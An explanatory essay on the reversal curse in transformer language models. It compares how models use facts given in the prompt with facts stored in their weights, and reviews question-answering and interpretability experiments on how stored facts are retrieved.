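# What the gap between in-context and in-weights inference implies about how transformers store knowledge

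## What it means for a fact to be in the weights or in the context

Large language models are programs that continue text, one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, use a neural-network design from 2017 called the transformer. A transformer can draw a fact from two places. A fact is in context if it appears in the text the model is currently reading, such as a question, a pasted document, or the earlier part of a conversation. A fact is in the weights, or stored, if the model can produce it without such text because training changed its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Weights are also called parameters, and a model often has billions of them. Much of the literature calls stored facts "parametric memory". It has no settled name for facts in context, though *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in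 Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "activation memory".

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) used the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" as training data. Both the person and the work are fictitious, so the models could not have encountered them in earlier training.

If the prompt, the text a user gives the model, says that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", the model can answer both "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Even the smallest GPT-3 model in the study, with 350 million parameters, reversed such statements correctly at least 96% of the time.

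Now suppose that the prompt holds only the question, and that the model saw the sentence during fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new texts. When asked about Daphne Barrington, the model often gives the right description, but when asked about the work, it almost never gives her name. The largest GPT-3 model scored 50% when the question followed the order of the training text and 0% when it reversed that order, although the training texts included thirty paraphrases of each fact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handled reversals nearly perfectly with the whole dataset in the prompt but got almost none right after fine-tuning.

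A forward query gives the name and asks for the description, following the order of the training sentence. A reverse query gives the description and asks for the name. The reversal curse is the failure to answer reverse queries after one-way training. Researchers often shorten the two directions to "A is B" and "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand is slightly misleading, because the relation usually has to flip as well. For example, the reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

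The context–weights gap is the difference between what a model can infer from a fact in its context and from the same fact in its weights. Reversal is the simplest case. Lampinen and colleagues also trained on pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and tested whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. Again the model did much better with the statements in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The model does not lack the idea that "A is B" implies "B is A", since it applies that idea without trouble to a sentence in its prompt. The open question is what the gap shows about how transformers store facts.

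### How a transformer handles a sentence

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every position in the text it then computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. Training consists of making those predictions better. For a text of *n* tokens, the penalty that training tries to reduce, the loss, is

loss = −[log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

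Each term covers one token and conditions only on the tokens to its left. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this kind of modelling "left-to-right", "causal" or "autoregressive". The network enforces the order with a causal mask, which lets the computation at each position use only that position and earlier ones. At the token "Barrington" in the example, the only context available is "Daphne Barrington", so anything else about her in the computation at that point has to come from the weights.

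The computation runs through a stack of layers, and what passes between them is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, brought into wide use. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

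h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The model turns the vector that comes out of the last layer into the probabilities for the next token.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's vector. If the prompt contains the Barrington sentence and then the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", the whole sentence lies to the left of the question, so the mask doesn't block access to it. Heads at the end of the question can move information there from the title, the name, or both.

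The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and cannot see any other:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the matching column of W₂ is what the layer adds when that pattern is present, which is why many researchers read MLP layers as key–value lookups and look for stored facts there. (A "key" in this sense is an input pattern. It has nothing to do with the keys of an attention head.)

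Training changes the weights through gradient updates. For each batch of text, the training program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on texts the researcher chooses. Once it ends, no token positions hold the Barrington sentence, so attention cannot retrieve it. Whatever remains of the sentence is a slight change in many weights.

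What a model's weights encode after training on a sentence depends on which predictions the sentence trained. The loss on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" contains terms for predicting the title after the name, but none for predicting the name after the title. Berglund and colleagues called the gradient update "myopic" for this reason. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, add that under a causal mask the subject's position cannot attend to the relation to its right, so a fact ends up keyed on the subject and the text before it. They contrast this with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides and in which the object of a fact can also serve as a key.

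The mask alone does not settle the matter, though. It determines what a single sentence trains, but a model that had seen many facts in both orders could in principle have learned to store new ones symmetrically, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments show that models mostly fail to do so, and the loss on one sentence is not enough to explain why.

This research repeatedly uses a model's log-probability for an answer, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. A value of −10.5 means roughly one chance in 36,000. The measure picks up associations too weak to produce a correct reply. If fine-tuning had left even a faint link from the title back to the name, "Daphne Barrington" should score higher after the title than an unrelated name does. Berglund and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two.

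### Absent, unreachable, restricted

A model that fails a question about something in its training data may still have learned the fact. Concluding that it never did conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The weights may not hold the fact at all, which I'll call absent storage. One can test for this by recreating the conditions of training as closely as possible and seeing whether the fact comes out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question at that point. If most of the replies to either task were correct, they counted the fact as encoded. Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts. The 27-billion version failed on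 23%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98%. Absent storage therefore explains a great deal about small models but very little about the largest, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. It also can't fully explain the Daphne Barrington case, since the fine-tuned model does produce her description when the question starts from her name.

The fact may instead be in the weights, but the question fails to retrieve it, a case of unreachable storage. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) described this possibility early on. A model might complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail on "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" In the paper's experiments with invented biographies, a model that had read each biography in only one wording could recite the text. Later training on question-answering still did not enable it to answer questions about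 people who were left out of that training, even though it had read their biographies.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolated the effect more cleanly. They trained one copy of a small model on invented country–capital facts written as plain statements, and a second copy on the same facts written both as statements and in four other formats, such as questions and "Capital of A: B". They then gave both copies identical training on new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete that statement for over 99% of the new facts. But when given the unfamiliar prompt "- Capital of X:", the statement-only copy got 0.0% right and the other copy got 97.7%.

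Since the training on the new facts was the same, the most likely cause of the failure is retrieval, and a second test supports this. The researchers replaced one internal vector in the failing copy, the one just before the answer, with the vector that the familiar wording produces. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3% without any change to the weights, so the answers were already stored. The experiment shows that a new wording can fail to retrieve a stored fact. It doesn't show whether a reverse query can fail for the same reason, because every question went from country to capital, the trained direction.

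Restricted storage is the claim that the weights hold the fact in a form that supports some inferences and not others. A printed phone book sorted by surname is similar, since it contains every number but is of little use to someone who has a number and wants the name. On this view, training enables the model to get from Daphne Barrington to the title but not back, however the reverse query is worded.

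The alternative would be a direction-agnostic representation, a single record of the fact that serves both forward and reverse queries. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for such a record in models whose training method had overcome the reversal curse, where it seemed most likely to exist, but did not find one. The internal vectors behind a forward answer and its reverse lay far apart, as if the model had stored two separate entries. When the researchers changed the training so that the model never had to predict the first-named entity, reversal accuracy fell to 0%. Their tests could detect only fairly simple (linear) connections between the two entries, so a subtler link remains possible.

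The distinction between restricted and absent storage depends partly on what counts as "the fact". If a fact is a pair of one-way associations, restricted storage just means that one is present and the other absent. The distinction between restricted and unreachable storage is more substantial because it leads to a prediction. If the reverse answer is in the weights but unreachable, some change of prompt, or some intervention like the vector swap, should bring it out without further training and without supplying the answer.

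That last condition is easy to break. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on forward queries and 74% on reverse ones, but that across the 13 models reverse queries were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form. They concluded that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that the model does have the two-way association. The multiple-choice result doesn't establish this, because the prompt lists the candidate names, and a model with only one-way storage can go from each name to its description and pick the one that matches. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of candidate names without listing them in the prompt, and there the fine-tuned model scored near zero. The two studies used different models and different kinds of fact, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a correct reverse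 answer is weak evidence that the weights store the reverse association if the model gives it only when the prompt contains the name.

### Two interpretations and a question about belief

One interpretation of the context–weights gap is that training on a sentence stores a one-way lookup in the weights, keyed on the subject, so the model can't retrieve the fact when a question starts from the other end of the sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the reversal curse to how training stores facts.

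The other interpretation explains the gap by how attention uses the context. A sentence in the prompt is still available token by token when the question arrives, so attention can find it from either the name or the title and work out the answer. On this interpretation, the flexibility comes from attention, and models could do worse with stored facts than with facts in context even if the stored format were not unusual. Both interpretations may be right, but they lead researchers to look for different things inside the model.

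It is also unclear whether a stored fact should be called a belief. Someone who believes that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can ordinarily say who directed it, but a model with that fact in its weights often cannot. Berglund and colleagues add that training teaches a model to predict what people would write, which need not be true, so its answers are at best indirect evidence of what, if anything, it believes.

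## Question-answering experiments: when a trained fact can and cannot be retrieved

Berglund and colleagues designed their main experiment so that the question itself was unlikely to be the cause of a wrong answer. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description, and assigned them at random to three groups of thirty. In one group, which included Daphne Barrington, every training sentence put the name first. In another, every sentence put the description first, for example "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts hold in both directions. Each fact had thirty paraphrases for each order in which it appeared, making 3,600 short training documents in total.

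The test used ten templates per direction that had not appeared in training, such as "Q: Who is [description]? A:". The largest GPT-3 model's 50% on forward queries and 0% on reverse ones came from the name-first group. For the description-first group it scored 96.7% and 0.1%. The gap between the two forward scores is partly due to scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. (People also recall sequences less well backwards, though Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect this stark.)

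A query that gives a description and asks for a name follows the training order for Uriah Hawthorne, whose description came first, and reverses it for Daphne Barrington, whose name came first. Both were tested with the same ten templates. The model nearly always answered correctly when the training sentence had put the description first and never when it had put the name first, so the type of request was not itself the problem.

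The log-probability test compared the correct name with a random one across four model sizes, with three training runs each. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one. Two statistical tests found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs, and the random name scored slightly higher in eleven of them. If the models had learned a weak reverse link that was hidden by noise, the correct name should have scored higher on average.

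More training data did not help either. The smallest GPT-3 model, trained on 40,000 documents covering a hundred celebrities per group with a hundred paraphrases each, scored 99.9% on forward queries for the description-first group and 0.0% on reverse queries. Reverse accuracy was also near zero in sweeps over training settings on that model and on Meta's Llama-7B.

These results support restricted storage. The fact is present, because the models answer forward queries about it, and the shared templates make it unlikely that the wording caused the failure. The log-probability result also fits, although a flat score after a failing prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, and the experiments of Jang and colleagues below show why.

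Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33%. This is weaker evidence about storage, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may never have stored some of the parent-to-child facts in any form.

One could still suspect that models fail because they have a poor grasp of inverse relations, such as parent and child. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated that possibility from the effect of word order in a controlled set of relations, and attributed the failure to order. When the training text contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were almost identical. So a model can store the reverse association if the training text states it, which again points to restricted storage: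 each direction is something the model has to learn separately. (Reversed text is not the only remedy. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report a model design that breaks the curse without it.)

### The same sentences in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues' in-context test gave the model one statement at a time, which is much easier than finding the right one among thousands. Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using the same 3,600 sentences to prompt and to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored both methods by comparing the probability of the right name with the probabilities of three wrong ones, so the near-zero result after fine-tuning means the model almost always gave a wrong name a higher probability.

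The fine-tuned model almost always chose the wrong name from the four options. The original model, which had never seen the celebrities, was right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen as targets in training (text it had to predict), whatever the description. Names in the both-orders group had followed a description in half of their sentences, so the model had practiced producing them. "Daphne Barrington" had appeared only at the start of sentences, so the model had not practiced producing that name.

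This allows an explanation that does not depend on how the weights store facts. Training may have created a link from the description back to Daphne Barrington, but the model may also have acquired a bias toward certain names that was strong enough to override the link. The reverse fact would then be stored but not retrievable.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on a training set that tests this. For sixty of the 120 celebrities in the dataset, the name always came before the description. The training set also included 120 examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, with no description, so that every name served as a target. The fine-tuned model still failed on reverse queries, and allowing up to sixteen attempts per question brought no improvement. If the model had only learned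 a habit of not producing these names, some of the sixteen attempts should have succeeded. The result therefore favours restricted storage over an output habit.

It doesn't exclude every version of the habit, though. The added examples taught the model to produce the names when asked for any name, but never in response to a description. The model could still have kept a narrower habit of answering descriptions only with names that had followed descriptions in training. The log-probability test of Berglund and colleagues helps a little, because the habit should suppress all names from name-first examples equally, so any reverse link would still put the right one ahead. But they drew the random names from the fine-tuning set, and if some of them belonged to description-first celebrities, the habit would also explain why the right name usually came out slightly behind. A cleaner test would rank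 each name only against others from its own group.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the model uses facts in its prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their experiments on a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, it did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some kinds of question, including syllogisms. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, even the larger model became much worse at reversing facts in its prompt. Neither result is evidence about storage, but they mean that a small gap can come from poor reading of the prompt as well as from good storage, so the score after fine-tuning is more informative than the gap.

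### Writing out the reasoning first

Many current models write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, so once a model has written down a fact stored in its weights, attention can read that fact like any other sentence in the prompt.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to make use of this. After fine-tuning the model on new facts, they showed it a few worked examples of reasoning from another model, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They also fine-tuned the model on a separate body of facts that they left out of the reasoning training, to see whether the skill would carry over.

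The model did well on syllogisms. Given training documents from which it could learn that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded (with invented words in place of the real ones), it had to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. With written reasoning, it scored close to a model that had all the documents in its prompt, and it did about as well on the second body of facts. Adding ready-made inferences to the training data, the usual remedy, did not measurably improve performance on facts without such additions.

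The model could recall each premise from its weights in the trained direction, but it could not reliably combine the two without writing them down. This part of the gap therefore has little to do with a missing or inaccessible fact. The conclusion was absent from the weights, but the training text had never stated it.

Strict reversals, which are reverse queries that no chain of other trained facts can answer, are a different case. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, reasoning raised the score above that of plain fine-tuning but left it well below the in-context score, and accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. In one successful example, the question asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model proposed a celebrity, recalled that person's description, and moved on to another when it didn't match. It went through twenty-two names before it reached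 Dominic Mullins, whose description matched.

Every step in this search goes from a name to a description, which is the trained direction. The model guesses a name and checks whether its description matches, much as one could find the owner of a phone number by reading through the directory. This works only if the model guesses the right name. The dataset has 120 names, so a model that tried twenty-three at random would hit the right one about one time in five. For real people, the list of candidates would be far too long to search this way.

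The check is also unreliable. In the Kraken example, the model attributes the mystery series "Celestial Detective" first to Maxwell Alderwood and later to Anneliese Worley, and never corrects the contradiction. Chaudhry and colleagues call this kind of factual self-verification brittle and cite it as one reason reasoning does not work as well as having the facts in context.

The low scores support restricted storage, since a model with a usable reverse link would have had little need to guess and verify. The form of the model's reasoning is weaker evidence. The prompt that produced the worked examples told the teacher model to recall only facts whose subject was the current focus of thought, and to guess and verify when that failed. The researchers had in effect built one-way recall into the training material, so a model that reasons this way is partly doing what it was taught.

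Reasoning also helps models answer ordinary factual questions that require no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that it brings out correct answers that are otherwise practically out of reach. The paper attributes this to the extra computation that extra tokens allow, whatever their content, and to related facts that the model writes down, which make the right answer easier to retrieve. This is good evidence that models store facts they can't retrieve without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but failed to recall without it, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions. The reverse gains are harder to interpret, because the final score doesn't show how the model found the answer. It may have retrieved a reverse association it had already stored, or it may have thought of a likely name and checked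 it forward.

### Richer facts and answers offered as options

Fine-tuned models can sometimes answer reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues also built a training set of 2,200 short encyclopedia-like articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The facts overlap and support one another, as facts about real animals do. After fine-tuning on these articles alone, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered reversed questions better than chance, though clearly worse than when it had the articles in its prompt.

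Their suggested explanation does not require two-way storage. Suppose the articles say that birds include eagles, and the test asks whether eagles are a type of bird. If the articles also say that eagles have wings, the model can get from "eagle" to "wings" in the trained direction and, because wings go with birds, reach the answer by a second route. Chaudhry and colleagues later used a simplified version of this benchmark to separate reversals with such a route from strict reversals, which have none. When a route existed, their reasoning model did much better than a model trained on data with ready-made inferences, but on strict reversals it did far worse than a model given the facts in context. Above-chance reversal in a rich body of facts is therefore compatible with one-way storage, and the extra routes may make the reversal curse less visible for well-documented topics.

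Models' success when given answer options may seem a stronger objection. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first sentences. They then asked each question in open form and again with four options. They scored the open answers by word overlap with the correct answer and the four-option answers by accuracy. The table gives the range across the six models; chance with four options is 25%.

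| Training order | Question | Open answer (overlap) | Four options (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name → description (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | description → name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | description → name (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | name → description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

For name-first facts, offering options raises performance on reverse questions from almost nothing to well above chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models understand that A and B are the same person and only struggle to recall the fact in reverse. But the options include the right name, so a model with only a one-way link from name to description could check each name by recalling its description, as with the multiple-choice questions of Calderon and colleagues. The description-first facts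 help to decide between these explanations. If options simply helped models retrieve a two-way record, they should do so for these facts too, but the models fell to chance in both directions.

Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' tendency to start recall from a name. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, the models usually wrote a sentence with a name as its subject. They did this even when the question supplied a description, in 70.5% to 97.4% of such cases, depending on the model and the group of facts. Starting from the name works if training linked the name to its description, but it fails for description-first facts. For example, one model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed the first underwater symphony, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed it, and then chose Pendleton.

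The models trained with the description first could produce Uriah Hawthorne's name from his description when given no options, but they did no better than guessing when the same question listed four names, including his. One-way storage alone doesn't predict this failure. The link from description to name was in the weights, but the multiple-choice format triggered recall from the names instead, so the models couldn't retrieve the stored fact in that format.

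This experiment supports two of the three claims. The contrast between name-first and description-first facts favours restricted storage, and the failure to use a working link in the four-option format shows that even a link in the right direction can be unreachable. Neither result shows a direction-agnostic record. The experiment is also another reason to distinguish recognition from recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families and sizes, so a model that passes a test with options may still be unable to produce the fact.

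### When the wording is the obstacle

The two-stage experiment by Jang and colleagues is the clearest case of a fact that is in the weights but that an ordinary request fails to retrieve. Their main experiments use Pythia-410M, a small open model. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 invented country–capital pairs only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms. The second stage was identical for both copies and covered 1,000 new pairs, each stated about eleven times and scattered through passages from Wikipedia.

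The researchers then tested 300 of the new pairs in eight wordings and averaged the results over eight repetitions of the whole procedure. The table gives seven of the eight wordings. Apart from the plain statement, none of them had appeared in either stage.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
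| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The two copies had learned the new facts equally well by every measure that used the training wording. Quadrupling the second stage left the statement-only copy at 0.0% on the list form, so weak learning did not explain the failure. The last few words of the prompt mattered most. The same copy got 94.8% right when the list form ended in "is" instead of a colon.

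What the model learned in the first stage carried over to other facts, even when the first-stage facts were false. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, the model later reached 63.9% on the list form for new facts. Training on currencies instead of capitals gave 90.0%. What the model learns from the varied wordings is thus largely separate from the facts themselves.

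The vector swap is evidence that the failing copy had the answers, because it raised that copy's accuracy on the list form from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse swap, which put the list-form vector into the working prompt, cut accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. A random vector of the same size did not restore any accuracy.

Vectors from prompts about other countries worked almost as well (0.951) as vectors from prompts about the same country, which might have carried the answer with them. Vectors from prompts about currencies did too (0.946). Since none of these other vectors could contain the missing capital, it must have come from the model's weights. The vector seems to supply a more general signal, roughly that the next word should be a stored attribute of the country in the prompt. This is unreachable storage in the full sense, because a change that contains no information about the answer is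 enough to retrieve it.

Jang and colleagues also applied the change while the model was learning the new statements, shifting the vector before the answer towards the one that other wordings produce. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3% with no intervention at test time. So the model's internal state when it learns a fact partly determines which wordings can later retrieve it.

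The size of the effect varies between models. Without any practice in the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is larger and was pretrained differently, already got 60.3% on the list form, while Llama-3.2-1B got 4.8%. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar kind of transfer. After a model was fine-tuned on sequences about some of its known subjects, it could retrieve facts about the others from the same kind of sequence. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning adds no new facts but teaches the model a new way to access old ones, by working out from the examples in the prompt which type of attribute to supply.

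### Is reversal failure the same kind of failure?

Both failures persist with longer training, and in both the model can answer one prompt but not another with the same meaning. Jang and colleagues' list form also shows why the flat log-probabilities in Berglund and colleagues' test can't settle whether the model stored the fact. Given the list prompt, the statement-only copy rarely ranked the correct capital first, even among a fixed set of 2,000 candidates, although its weights held the answer. A model's output can therefore give little sign of a stored fact when the prompt fails to retrieve it.

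Practice helped models retrieve facts in a new wording but not in reverse. With 10 of the 1,000 new facts written in the five forms, the list form retrieved 12.2% of the facts that had appeared only as statements. With 50 it retrieved 38.1%, and with 200 it retrieved 74.4%. Berglund and colleagues gave their models the equivalent practice in reversal, since a third of the celebrities appeared in both orders. In the larger dataset that was a hundred celebrities, and reverse accuracy was still 0.0%. The models and datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but if both were problems of access, it is hard to see why ten examples would help with a new wording and a hundred would do nothing for a reverse query.

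The models' familiarity with the request supports the same conclusion. Jang and colleagues' statement-only copy had never practised answering a list prompt, but Berglund and colleagues' models had practised going from descriptions to names, and did so almost without error for Uriah Hawthorne and the rest of his group. They still failed to name Daphne Barrington from her description, which they should have been able to do if an unfamiliar request were the only problem.

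The prompts also differ in content. Jang and colleagues always name the country and ask for the capital, so the working and failing prompts contain the same starting point for the lookup. Swapping the vector changes how the model uses that starting point. A reverse query would require the model to predict the country from the capital, which the second stage did not train it to do. On the one-way account, the model has no entry stored under the capital, so a better internal state would not help it retrieve the country.

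That remains an inference, but a small addition to Berglund and colleagues' design would test it. One could take the vector just before the answer from a query that correctly returns Uriah Hawthorne and put it into the failing query about the director of "A Journey Through Time". If the model then answered "Daphne Barrington", the reverse fact would have been in the weights but unreachable. If the swap failed, restricted storage would be the better explanation, although another intervention might still succeed.

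## Measurements inside pretrained models: how a stored fact is recalled

According to the one-way account, a model trained on "A is B" has an entry under A and none under B. Question-answering tests support this only indirectly, because they don't examine the inside of the network. Researchers have looked for such entries more directly by reading the vectors inside a model while it recalls a fact, and by disabling parts of the model to see which ones matter. Almost all of this work uses forward queries about facts from pretraining, the first phase of training on a large body of text.

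### One MLP layer as a lookup

The key–value reading concerns the MLP layers, whose formula, MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, looks more like a lookup when written as a sum:

MLP(h) = σ(k₁·h + c₁) v₁ + σ(k₂·h + c₂) v₂ + … + b₂

Here kᵢ is the i-th row of W₁ (a key), vᵢ is the matching column of W₂ (a value), and cᵢ is the i-th number in b₁. The product kᵢ·h is large when the incoming vector h contains the pattern that the key responds to. The function σ turns this product into a strength, which is zero or near zero when the match is poor. The layer then multiplies vᵢ by this strength and adds the result to the residual stream.

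*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through an idealised case, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first copies a signal for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", because the MLP layer at that position has no access to the earlier token. Multiplying by W₁ then tests for the combination of names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one key scores 1 for each name and its c is −1. With both names present, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With "Jordan" alone, as in a sentence about the river, the total is 0 and the entry adds nothing. The activation function σ does the gating by setting weak or negative totals to zero.

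For the full name, the layer adds the entry's value, stored in W₂, which contains directions for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A later attention head carries them to the position of "plays", where the model predicts the next token. In this picture the fact is the link between a key and a value. That link is in the weights whether or not the input mentions Jordan, which is why Beckmann compares it to a dispositional belief.

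The key–value reading goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 keys and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in each key's texts. They found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the texts. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

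To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each one by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top-scoring token matched the token that actually followed the key's strongest example for up to 3.5% of entries. This rate is low, but a random token would match only 0.0004% of the time.

Neither result means that each entry holds one fact. A typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual entry's. The patterns were phrases and topics, so the study didn't show that an entry could hold a fact such as Jordan's sport.

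The lookup is also only one way to describe the matrix multiplication. Beckmann points out that the same product can equally be described as combining many inputs into one output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. Models also represent far more properties than they have entries, so they spread each property over many entries, which is called superposition. Beckmann argues that the lookup account still holds, because the weights still link a direction in the incoming vector to a direction in the outgoing one. But the "Michael Jordan entry" is then a pattern across many rows of W₁, and inspecting one row would not reveal it.

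### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

A lookup at "Jordan" alone doesn't put "basketball" at the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the rest of the process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a 48-layer GPT-2 (2019) and the 28-layer GPT-J (2021). For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

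They concluded that recall has three steps. In the first, which they call enrichment, early MLP layers add a lot of information related to the subject to the vector at its last token. In the second, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position of the prompt. Attention heads there then extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector.

Information moves between positions only through attention, so the researchers could find out when it moves by blocking attention. They prevented the final position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation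 before it receives anything decisive about the subject.

To see what the subject's vector contained by then, they applied the model's output step to it, as if the computation had ended at that layer, and listed the 50 top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They compared these lists with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject. The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and was much lower at other positions. In GPT-2 the share was only 4.1% for the average of the subject's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so the layers had added most of the content.

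The early MLP layers turn out to be the main source of information about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten of these layers in a row at the subject's last token reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. This is the study's strongest support for the key–value reading.

For the last step, they applied the output step to what each attention layer added at the final position, and counted an extraction when the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, against 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention again lowered the rate:

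| What the final position could attend to | Queries with an extraction by attention |
|---|---|
| Every token | 68.2% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |
| Everything except the non-subject tokens | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject tokens | 30.2% |

Attention did more than copy the answer. Just before an extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector, and the attention layer moved it to first place. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers subject vectors from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

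Reading a middle layer through the output step is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. Blocking can also miss information that moved before the blocked window, which may be why about 30% of queries still showed an extraction without the subject. Nearly a third of queries never showed an extraction, so the model must have produced those answers in some other way.

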